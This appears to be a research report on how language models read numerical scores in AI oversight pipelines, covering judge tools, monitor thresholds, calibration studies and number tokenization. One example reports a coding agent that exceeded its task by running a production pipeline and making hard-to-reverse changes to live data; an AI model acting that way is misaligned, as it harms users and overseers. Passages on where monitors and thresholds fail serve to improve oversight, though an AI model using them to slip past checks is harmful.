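# Can language models be trusted to read numerical scores in AI oversight?

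## How scores travel as text through an oversight pipeline

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stepping in when it does something it should not. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give much of this work to other language models. One model reads a record of what another has done and writes a verdict, often as a number, such as 7 out of 10 for deception or a risk of 0.73. A person or a program may read the number, but it may also go into the prompt of another model, which has to read it as text along with the rest of the prompt. The oversight can then fail simply because that model misreads the number.

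The main reason to use models for oversight is that there is too much for people to check. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that the behaviours a new model might show are too many and too complicated for researchers to test by hand. For models already in use, OpenAI runs automated checks on 99.9% of its internal traffic from coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands on their own), and no team of people could read all that traffic as it happens.

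In this report, a *judge* is a language model that rates a text, an answer or a transcript. A *monitor* is a model or classifier that checks another system's behaviour and reports how risky that behaviour looks. The two overlap, since a monitor that rates transcripts from 1 to 10 does the same task as a judge.

### Petri's judge and its scores

Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a good example of where numerical scores enter an oversight pipeline. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, has since taken over Petri's development.

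In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an audit involves three models. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor* starts from a short written scenario, invents a user to fit it, writes the target's standing instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. It can fake the output of the target's tools, and it can rewind and try a different approach when the target resists. The *judge* then reads the transcript, including abandoned branches, and rates it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in scales, or "dimensions". Each rating comes with a justification that cites specific messages.

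A rubric defines the scores, though often only at the ends of the scale. Anthropic's *Scorer*, an older page of Petri's documentation, gives a sample rubric for power-seeking in which 1 means no power-seeking and 10 means active attempts to acquire power, with no definition for a 6. Anthropic therefore tells anyone who writes a new rubric to read a sample of transcripts and check the judge's scores against them.

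Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios on each target with two different auditors, and three judges scored every transcript, which makes 1,086 scores per target. Ordinary software then averages the scores from repeated runs of a scenario or, if the user prefers, takes the median, mode or maximum, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. The viewer described in Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* sorts the transcripts by their score for "concerning" behaviour, highest first, and people start reading at the top.

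Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises readers to compare runs rather than rely on absolute scores. A judge's 6 on one dimension may not mean the same as its 6 on another, but the judge is fairly consistent within a single rubric, so the difference between two runs scored with the same rubric is more informative than either score alone. Anthropic adds a reason unrelated to the judge: a target's average depends on the share of scenarios that gave it a real opportunity to misbehave, and that share is largely arbitrary.

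Petri's documentation is right to warn about absolute scores, and the warning applies to any rule that sends targets to a human reviewer at or above a fixed score. Suppose a judge marks everything one point too high, giving two targets 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 5. The gap is still 2, so anyone comparing the targets reaches the correct conclusion. But a rule that sends everything at 6 or above to a reviewer now picks up the second target by mistake.

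The *threshold* in such a rule is the value at which a score triggers a different action. Petri uses a threshold in an optional filter. A target that notices it is in a test may behave differently, so the filter has a model rate each of the auditor's moves for realism, from 0.0 to 1.0, before the target sees it. By default, the filter passes moves rated 0.6 or above and returns lower ones to the auditor with feedback. If the rating model fails to produce a valid score, the filter approves the move, according to Meridian Labs' *Approvals*. That is a reasonable choice where the worst outcome is a spoiled test, but in a monitor that guards a company's servers, it would approve every action that lacked a valid score.

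### Severity levels and stepped scores

Other systems use coarser scales. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which assigns severity levels. OpenAI sends the higher-severity cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The level determines who looks at a case and how soon, which doesn't require a decimal score.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies run language models, uses decimal scores with only a few possible values. Its filters for harmful content and for attacks on the prompt return a severity score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which allows six values. A customer who sets the threshold at 0.7 would get the same result from 0.65 or 0.75, because no score lies between 0.6 and 0.8. *Score definitions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, distinguishes the severity score, which measures how strongly the content matches a category such as violence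 or hate, from a confidence score, which measures how sure the model is. A reader could not tell from a decimal alone which of the two it was. Bedrock gives a confidence score only when it looks for personal information. The severity score does not block anything by itself, so the customer's own application has to act on it.

### Four jobs in reading 0.73

In a small oversight pipeline, for example, a monitor model reads a coding agent's transcript and writes "risk score: 0.73". A second model receives that line and an instruction to escalate anything above 0.7 to a human reviewer. The second model should clearly escalate this case, but doing so involves four separate tasks, and the phrase "reading the score" hides the differences between them.

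The model has to recognise the digits in the score. A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, first splits the text into *tokens*, the units that the model processes. A number such as 0.73 may be one token or several, depending on the model. The model might lose a digit, or swap two and read 0.37. Or it might pick up the wrong number, since the prompt also contains 0.7 and perhaps message labels and yesterday's scores. Asking the model to copy out the score tests only whether it can read the right digits.

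A model that reads a score of 0.73 has to represent how large the number is. It could copy the digits perfectly and still represent the score only as "fairly high", without distinguishing 0.73 from 0.69. A copying test cannot reveal this, so researchers examine the model's internal states. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states to test what information they contain. If a probe can recover the value 0.73 from the hidden state, then that state encodes how large the number is. The probe does not show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

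The size of a score also depends on its scale, which the number alone doesn't show. Scores run from 1 to 10 in Petri's logs but from 0 to 1 in the charts in *Petri 2.0*, so a "1" is the lowest rating in the logs and the highest in the charts. A high score is bad on most of Petri's dimensions but good on a few, such as "admirable". The second model in the example could know exactly where 0.73 lies between 0 and 1 and still mistake it for a safety score.

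The model then compares the score with 0.7. Because 0.73 and 0.7 are close and have different numbers of digits, a model might treat 0.7 as 0.73 rounded off and call them equal. It might also misread whether the rule includes the threshold itself. Petri's realism filter approves a score equal to the threshold, whereas "anything above 0.7" excludes 0.70. These mistakes matter most for scores near the threshold.

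Finally, the model has to act on the score. It may state correctly that 0.73 is above 0.7 but fail to escalate because the transcript looks harmless, the agent's explanation is persuasive, or another line in the prompt warns against false alarms. It may also wrongly escalate at 0.65 to be safe. The instruction in the example allowed no discretion, though some designers would welcome a little.

Most of these failures look the same from the outside, because in each one a case that should have reached a human reviewer did not. But they need different repairs. Writing numbers more clearly might help a model that loses digits, but it would not help one that reads 0.73 correctly and disregards it. Researchers have mostly tested the jobs one at a time, often with small open models and general number tasks, and few have followed a score through a complete pipeline.

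### Writing the score in the first place

All four jobs begin once the score exists. Producing the 0.73 takes a different skill from reading it, since the monitor has to reduce a long, messy record to one number. If that number is wrong, even a reader that reads it perfectly will pass the error on.

How far a severity score is off depends partly on which model writes it. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that also makes monitoring software, had 16 models rate 2,904 coding-agent transcripts for severity from 1 to 10. In one transcript, an agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but instead ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spotted the violation but gave it a 2, reasoning that the fix was correct and no harm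 had followed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7. With an alarm threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5's score would have raised an alarm among these four.

Apollo Research measured whether a model ranks transcripts correctly by severity, which is enough for someone who wants to read the worst fifty, and whether its scores are at the right level, which a fixed threshold requires. Claude Sonnet 5, with its built-in reasoning switched off, ranked the transcripts well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 with the reference scores (1 would be perfect agreement). But its scores were off by 0.96 of a point on average, and a one-point error is enough to move a 6 across a threshold of 7. The reference scores came from a more elaborate chain of language models, so these figures measure agreement with that chain rather than accuracy.

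The level of the scores also seems easier to disturb than their order. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) reports a follow-up with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in which the researchers removed the detailed 1–10 rubric from the prompt. The average error grew by 0.084 of a point, while the rank correlation changed by 0.003, well within the noise. The shift in level is small, and the test was biased towards finding one because the reference scores were based on the same rubric. Stopping the models from writing out their reasoning had a larger effect, adding 0.254 of a point to the average error and lowering the correlation by 0.073. The choice of scale can also change scores.

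Apollo Research uses "calibration" to mean accuracy of level. This report uses the stricter meaning, in which *calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Among all the cases where a calibrated monitor gives a 0.73 probability that the agent misbehaved, the agent misbehaved in about 73 out of 100. A severity of 0.73 can't be checked against a frequency in this way. The second model in the example can't tell whether 0.73 is a probability or a severity unless somebody specifies it in the prompt.

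### When code can make the comparison

A few lines of ordinary code can apply the rule in the example without a second model. They can read 0.73 from a fixed field, compare it with 0.7 and escalate the case, the same way every time. Petri's realism filter already works like this, with a model writing the rating and the threshold set as a parameter in the software. Code is the better choice whenever the score appears in a predictable place and the decision depends on the score alone. The designer still has to decide what happens when the score is missing, and code cannot correct a score that the monitor got wrong.

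Other decisions depend on more than the score. Suppose the monitor wrote 0.73 because the agent deleted a folder, but the transcript contains a message from the user asking for exactly that. Somebody has to read the message and decide how much to discount the score. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which introduces the company's real-time monitor for coding agents, ranks the user's authorisation as the most important consideration in scoring an action, and comparing two numbers cannot establish whether the user gave it. The transcript also matters in Petri, where a high "auditor_failure" score from the judge means that the test itself went wrong and the target's other scores may be noise. Meridian Labs therefore tells users to open the transcript before drawing any conclusion.

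A model may have to do that weighing when there are too many cases for people to review. In Bloom, Anthropic's companion tool to Petri, a judge scores each transcript and a "meta-judge" then analyses the whole set. Apollo Research also recommends combining several monitors with a meta-grader where accuracy matters most. Even then, code can compare 0.73 with the threshold of 0.7 and write "above the threshold" in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to compare the numbers. The model still has to judge how much that result should count against a message in which the user asked for the deletion.

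## How tokenizers split numbers

Before a model can compare 0.73 with 0.7, its tokenizer has to split both numbers into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers choose before training. For numbers, they have mostly used four schemes: splitting by frequency, one token per digit, and groups of up to three digits, counted from either the left or the right. The choice makes a large difference to sums with long numbers, but only a small one to short scores.

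### Four ways to split 1234567

The oldest scheme treats numbers like any other text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary. It starts with single characters, finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds the pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, and so do some numbers, but with little pattern. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. According to the blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 split the consecutive numbers 2249, 2250 and 2251 into 2|249, 22|50 and 225|1, which have no tokens in common. You have to run such a tokenizer to find out how it splits a number like 1234567.

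The simplest fix is to give every digit its own token, so 1234567 becomes 1|2|3|4|5|6|7. The model then needs only ten number tokens and can learn to add column by column, but long numbers use many tokens.

Grouping digits in threes lets a tokenizer represent a number with fewer tokens. The vocabulary then has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all. The number 1234567 becomes 123|456|7 if the tokenizer groups from the left, or 1|234|567 if it groups from the right, with the breaks where English writers put commas. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain that their open model groups from the right so that each three-digit token has a fixed place value.

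When digits are grouped from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the number. The token 123 is worth 123 thousand in 123456, 1.23 million in 1234567 and 12.3 million in 12345678. In a number with *n* digits, where *n* is at least three, the first token counts in units of 10^(*n*−3), so its value depends on how many digits follow, which the model has not read yet. When digits are grouped from the right, the last token always counts ones, the token before it thousands, and the one before that millions. The model still has to determine how many tokens follow the first one, but a token's unit can only be a power of a thousand.

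### After the decimal point

The newer schemes split the digits before and after a decimal point separately. Under either kind of three-digit grouping, 0.9 becomes 0|.|9, 0.90 becomes 0|.|90, and 0.11 becomes 0|.|11. The model receives the same tokens 9, 90 and 11 that it would receive for whole numbers. After a decimal point, 9 and 90 have equal value and 11 is much smaller, even though as whole numbers 90 is ten times 9 and 11 is larger than 9. A model that doesn't account for this difference can make the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

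The value of a token after the decimal point depends on where the token ends. A token *c* whose last digit is in the *k*th decimal place adds *c*/10^*k* to the number, so the 9 in 0.9 adds 9/10, the 90 in 0.90 adds 90/100 and the 11 in 0.11 adds 11/100. A longer decimal such as 0.7315 needs two tokens after the point. Grouping the digits from the left gives 731|5, or 731/1,000 plus 5/10,000. Grouping them from the right gives 7|315, or 7/10 plus 315/10,000.

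Grouping digits from the right keeps place values steady in whole numbers but makes them less steady in decimals. Adding a zero to the end of 0.7315 doesn't change its value, but it turns 7|315 into 73|150, so both tokens change. Grouping from the left turns 731|5 into 731|50, so the first token stays the same. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) therefore proposes grouping whole-number parts from the right and decimal parts from the left, though it offers no experiments.

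With one token per digit, 0.7315 becomes 0|.|7|3|1|5. The first token after the point is always the tenths digit, so 0.9 and 0.90 start with the same three tokens. A digit's value still depends on its position, since the 5 is worth 5/10,000 only because it comes fourth after the point, but the model doesn't also have to account for how many digits each token contains.

### Which models use which scheme

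Model developers split numbers in different ways. Meta used single digits in Llama 1 and 2 and switched to groups of three digits in Llama 3, while Alibaba kept single digits in its Qwen models (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). The dates below come mainly from Singh and Strouse and from Buckley (2024, *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*).

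| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | no fixed pattern | GPT-3 (2020), Gopher (2021), Chinchilla (2022), Claude 2.1 (2023) |
| One digit per token | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | PaLM (2022), Llama 1 and 2 (2023), Mistral (2023), Gemma 3 (2025), probably Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
| Threes from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024), Llama 3 (2024), GPT-5 (2025) |
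| Threes from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Claude 3 (2024) and probably later Claude models, Trinity Large (2026) |

The entries for Claude and Gemini are less certain than the rest. Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, so Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" while limiting how many tokens it could write. With a limit of two tokens it wrote "1", and with three it wrote "1000". These results fit a split of 1|000, plus an extra token that Claude puts before numbers. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left would have produced "100" first.

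The evidence for how later Claude models split numbers is mostly token counts. *ctok*, an unofficial tool that reconstructs these counts for models up to Claude Fable 5, is based on the assumption that digits are grouped in threes from the right. But 12345 takes two tokens whether it is split as 12|345 or 123|45, so token counts can't be used to determine the direction of grouping.

Buckley lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as grouping digits in threes from the left. Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that Gemini 2.5's token count rises by one with each digit, which suggests that each digit is its own token. Either Google changed the scheme or Buckley's entry is wrong. OpenAI seems to have kept its scheme. Playcode's company blog post *real price of frontier models* reports that token counts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 exactly matched those from the public tokenizer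 that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

### Sums with long numbers

Most of the evidence that these schemes matter comes from addition. Singh and Strouse had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers of seven to nine digits. Both models group digits from the left, but commas force grouping from the right. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well, and extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help, so the gain very likely came from the change in grouping.

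One of their sums, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, shows the difficulty. Grouped from the right, 8|302|080 plus 3|529|456 gives 11|831|536, and each token in the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same position. Grouped from the left, 830|208|0 plus 352|945|6 gives 118|315|36. The answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so its tokens don't line up with theirs. On sums of this kind, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the numbers were written without commas. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token starts, was wrong.

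Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, ran into a similar problem when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer also groups digits from the left. The calculator worked well when they aligned numbers by their first digit but badly when they aligned them by their last, as people do on paper.

Buckley repeated the addition test on newer models in 2024, with 300 sums for each. GPT-4o got 94% right by default and 98.3% with commas. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, got 99% by default. Haiku's result can't be attributed to its tokenizer alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic also trained their models differently.

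Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers avoids that difficulty. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, trained models of 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters with one, two or three digits per token. Although the digit groups were already aligned by place value, one digit per token gave the 0.9-billion-parameter models the best results for adding whole numbers, adding decimals and multiplying, with a large lead on numbers longer than any in the training data. In the larger models, two- and three-digit tokens at best matched one-digit tokens. However, each model learned only one task, which is very different from how a commercial model learns arithmetic. Yang and colleagues also found that changing the tokenizer of an already trained model lowered its performance.

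Bie and colleagues tested much stronger models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, though newer ones have since replaced them. They asked each model 10,000 questions of the form "What is A + B?", with 100 questions for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Its few errors came from not running the code or from miscopying the result.

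The decline was uneven. GPT-5 did better at lengths divisible by three, where every token holds three digits. Misalignment errors, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways, followed the same cycle of three in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. For example, moving 555555 one place to the left before adding 123456 gives 5679006 instead of 679011. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the most common shift was three places, the length of one full token. In Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 it was one place, and those models showed no cycle of three.

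If Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits from the right, as Claude 3 did, then grouping from the right does not remove the cycle. The problem may be the mixture of long and short tokens, regardless of which end the short token is on.

The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce such errors, although mixed token lengths may cancel part of the benefit. This is plausible because a 60-digit number takes 60 tokens as single digits but only 20 in groups of three, so single digits give a model more places to lose track. But all the single-digit models in the study came from Google, so the difference could also be due to Google's training. The study's evidence that tokenization affects which mistakes a model makes is stronger than its evidence that either scheme leads to fewer mistakes.

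Tokenization does not explain every failure. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that all the models it tested, whatever their tokenizer or size, had trouble adding several numbers at once because they looked only one digit ahead for a carry.

### What the model has to predict

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that tokenization matters more for how a model learns to write numbers than for how it reads them, which is the focus of most of these studies. A language model writes one token at a time, and training corrects each token separately. If 578 is a single token, the model has to choose it from a thousand possibilities in one step. With one token per digit, it chooses from ten possibilities three times. Random guessing succeeds one time in a thousand either way, but the feedback is different. A model that writes 579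 as one token gets no credit for the 5 and the 7, whereas a model that writes one digit at a time gets a separate correction for each.

To separate reading from writing, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit sums in four versions. The numbers in the question were either single digits or whole tokens, and so, independently, was the answer. The models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably whichever way they read the question, and the models that wrote whole tokens did not. The best models of each version make the picture less tidy:

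| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100% |
| whole tokens | single digits | 98.6% |
| single digits | whole tokens | 98.9% |
| whole tokens | whole tokens | 85.3% |

Reading single digits clearly helped the best of the models that wrote whole tokens, so the input is not irrelevant.

The models also differed internally. Just before the answer, linear probes could recover all three digits from models about to write them as one token, but only the first digit from models about to write them one at a time. The answers in this experiment were written backwards, units first, so no digit depended on a later one. When Baeumel and colleagues switched to normal order, where a carry from a later digit can change an earlier one, the probes also recovered some information about the later digits.

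In oversight, this matters more for the judge or monitor that writes a score than for the model that reads it. Suppose 0.79 and 0.80 are about equally good scores. A monitor with three-digit tokens chooses directly between 79 and 80, but one with single-digit tokens has to choose 7 or 8 first. It is unclear whether this changes the scores of real monitors. The experiment tested addition on models with about 3.4 million parameters, without the later stages of training that commercial models go through.

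Researchers rarely report which scheme their models use. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different schemes without saying so. Readers can't tell whether the effect on those comparisons was negligible or decisive. If Llama 3 beats Qwen 2.5 on a number task, the reason may be partly that the two models split numbers differently.

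### How much of this applies to short scores

None of these experiments tested a model reading a score in an oversight prompt, so this paragraph is an inference from arithmetic. Grouping digits in threes splits 0.73 into 0|.|73 and 8/10 into 8|/|10, whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, because the direction matters only for runs of more than three digits. With one token per digit, the scores become 0|.|7|3 and 8|/|1|0. When a run of digits is a single token, a model can't slip by a whole token within it.

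Language models generally handle short numbers better than long ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o added whole numbers almost perfectly in the shortest of four length ranges but got only about 15% right in the longest. With decimals, its accuracy fell from 90% to below 5%. Even with short numbers, the strongest models averaged below 20% on fractions and scientific notation, but those tasks involved calculation, which is much harder than recognising 8/10 as a rating.

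Short scores can still be hard to compare when they have different numbers of digits after the decimal point. When a model with three-digit tokens compares 0.73 with a threshold of 0.7, the tokens that differ are 73 and 7, and the model has to treat the 7 as seventy hundredths. Yang and colleagues found that models picked the larger of two whole numbers more accurately when both had the same number of digits, even though those pairs shared their leading digits, which should have made them harder. Models might also compare scores more accurately when the scores have the same number of decimal places.

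Long decimals can still get into a pipeline when software passes on an unrounded average. If three judges give a transcript 6, 7 and 7, a typical program prints the average as 6.666666666666667. The digits after the point become five tokens if the tokenizer groups them in threes, or fifteen if it splits them into single digits, and almost none of these tokens carry useful information. Rounding to one decimal place solves this, as long as the software applies any threshold first. Otherwise, a 6.96 would round to 7.0 and meet a threshold of 7.

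## How models store the size of a number, and how this resembles human number sense

When a model reads a score such as 0.73, the tokens give it the digits, but it still has to work out how large the number is. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, and researchers who study the internals of language models have borrowed their methods and some of their theories. These researchers have found that models represent the same number in several ways, some of which keep its exact digits while others keep only its rough size.

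### How people compare numbers

People asked which of two numbers is larger answer faster when the numbers are farther apart, so they compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2. This is the *distance effect*. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) describes two related findings. In the *size effect*, people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although the gap is the same. In the *ratio effect*, people answer faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one increases. Most of this research used whole numbers from 1 to 9.

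The usual explanation is that people place numbers on a mental number line on which equal steps look smaller among larger numbers. If each number *x* sits at the point log *x*, the perceived difference between *x* and *y* depends on

|log *x* − log *y*| = |log(*x*/*y*)|,

so only their ratio matters. Take two pairs of risk scores that are both 0.05 apart. The ratio of 0.10 to 0.05 is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. The ratio of 0.95 to 0.90 is about 1.06, and its logarithm is 0.05. On this line the low pair is about thirteen times as far apart as the high pair, so a reader who relied on it would easily tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk but might confuse 90% with 95%. If the monitor reported the chance that the agent had behaved well, the high pair would become 0.10 and 0.05, and the difficulty would switch to the other pair. This is only arithmetic, since the psychologists did not test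 risk scores.

According to research reviewed in *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025), young children and people with little formal education tend to space numbers logarithmically, compressing the larger ones together. Education makes the spacing more even, but some compression persists when people estimate or work with large numbers.

People also process the digits of a number separately. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a 1981 study by Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu in which reaction times jumped where the tens digit changed, and a 2001 study by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes that showed separate processing of tens and units. For example, people compare 42 and 57 faster than 47 and 62, even though the numbers in each pair are almost equally far apart on a number line. Both digits of 57 are larger than those of 42,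 but 62 has a smaller units digit than 47, and this conflict slows people down.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B, a small open model, made when adding several numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct total was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. It usually got a single digit wrong and the rest right, whereas a model that added approximate sizes would have given answers close to the correct total.

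Levy and Geva then trained probes to find the digits in the model's hidden states. Each probe places a digit *t* on a circle, at the point

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)),

so that the ten digits sit like hours on a clock face, with 9 next to 0. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2000 and tested them on the other 200. On average over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. A circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 reads 375 as one token and Mistral reads it as three, so this code does not simply copy the way the tokenizer splits the number.

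To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva also changed them. Given "375 + 0 =", Llama 3 8B normally answers 375. Rotating the tens circle by half a turn should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of trials, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. The same kind of change to a straight-line code for the whole value worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore influence what the model writes, but their success rate is so low that the model probably uses other codes too, a possibility Levy and Geva accept.

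### Waves of different lengths

The circle for the last digit is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers, since 3, 13 and 23 land on the same point. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even. One that repeats every thousand changes so slowly that it gives only a number's rough size. Several waves together can identify a number exactly. Researchers call this a Fourier code, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves.

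*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises 2024 work in which Zhou and colleagues found such waves in GPT-2 XL and other models. The slow waves helped the models approximate the size of an answer, and the fast ones helped them get the exact digits.

Waves also help researchers read numbers out of a model accurately. Earlier researchers had used straight-line probes, which recovered values poorly, and concluded that models store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe out of waves instead. They applied it to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer, in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. These models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999.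 In nearly all of them, the probe almost perfectly identified numbers it had not seen in training.

In the smallest Llama model, the probe failed on only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those four to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is modest evidence, from only four numbers, that the model uses the pattern. Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B showed little sign of the pattern in its embeddings. It still got more than 99% of additions and subtractions right, so a model can evidently do arithmetic well without the pattern in its embeddings.

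Bolton and colleagues looked for traces of the waves in multiplication errors. When the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave a wrong product, it missed by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A model that had kept the rough size and the odd-even wave but lost the exact digit would make errors like these. However, they did not examine hidden states, and Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B did not show the same odd-even pattern.

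Waves are also easy to overinterpret. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including language models of several designs and older word embeddings. It found the same peaks even in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text, which involves no model.

They then trained a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a linear probe did no better than guessing at reading the last digit from its embeddings. On the Transformer, the same kind of probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues proved how this can happen. A strong wave means that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending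 in 4. But the individual embeddings can be so scattered around those averages that the groups overlap and the probe can't separate them.

### A compressed scale for size

Digits and fast waves identify a number without giving its place on a number line. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) looks for such a line in a model's hidden states. It puts 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 into short sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity" and measures the distance between the hidden states for every pair. These distances should follow the ordinary gaps between the numbers if the model spaces them evenly, or the gaps between their logarithms if it compresses them.

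The logarithms fitted the distances better than the ordinary gap did in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, at every layer in the second half of each network. In Llama's best layers, they explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the ordinary gap. The logarithms also fitted better in Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, though less closely than in the other two models. The number of digits explained only 8% to 15% of the variation, compared with 55% to 63% for logarithmic size.

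This may seem to contradict earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who used linear probes and concluded that models store values evenly. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can also recover values from a compressed, logarithmic curve, because the curve is smooth and any short stretch of it is nearly straight.

AlQuabeh and colleagues got more mixed results. They gave models numbers clustered around successive powers of ten and found the line along which the hidden states varied most. Their index of spacing along this line is 1 for logarithmic spacing, lower for stronger compression and higher for weaker. It was 1.05 for Mistral 7B, 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B, but 1.33 for Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 3.1 8B the numbers were barely in order along the line, so their spacing means little. When the researchers instead used the line that best predicted the numbers, they found much weaker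 compression in most of the same models.

As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings of letters, matched to the numbers by length in tokens. In most models, the strings formed a less orderly line than the numbers did. In Pythia, however, they were almost as well ordered as the numbers and had practically the same compression, with an index of 0.53. Part of Pythia's apparent number line may therefore reflect the length of the text rather than the size of the number.

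Tests on the numbers from 1 to 9 avoid the problem of length. Shah and colleagues tested six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that numbers close in value had similar internal representations. On average, a straight line relating similarity to distance explained 95% of the variation. The ratio effect was weaker, and the size effect was strong only when the numbers were written as digits rather than words. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found distance and ratio effects in BERT and Qwen2.5-Math across sentences about counting, adding and comparing. The size effect appeared in Qwen2.5-Math in only some of these tasks.

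Most scores in oversight are decimals or small whole numbers, and there is much less evidence about decimals. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) tested decimals from 0 to 1 on embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. A linear formula could reconstruct the decimals from the embeddings with high accuracy. But the main direction in which the embeddings varied accounted for less than 40% of the variation, so most of the variation had little to do with size, and a reader of scores would have to ignore it. The paper did not test for logarithmic spacing, and embedding models are not judges, so it remains an assumption that a judge compresses the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 as logarithmic spacing would predict.

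### Where numbers gain a digit

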